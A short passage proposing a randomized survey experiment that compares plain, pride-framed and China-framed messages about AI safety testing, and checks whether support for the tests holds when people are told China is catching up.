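Researchers could test whether tailoring works by randomly giving people a plain safety message, a version about pride, a version about China, or no message. They would need to measure more than support for safety tests, because the version about China could raise that support and still leave people less willing to keep the tests if America fell behind. Researchers could then tell everyone that China is catching up and ask whether they would still want the tests.
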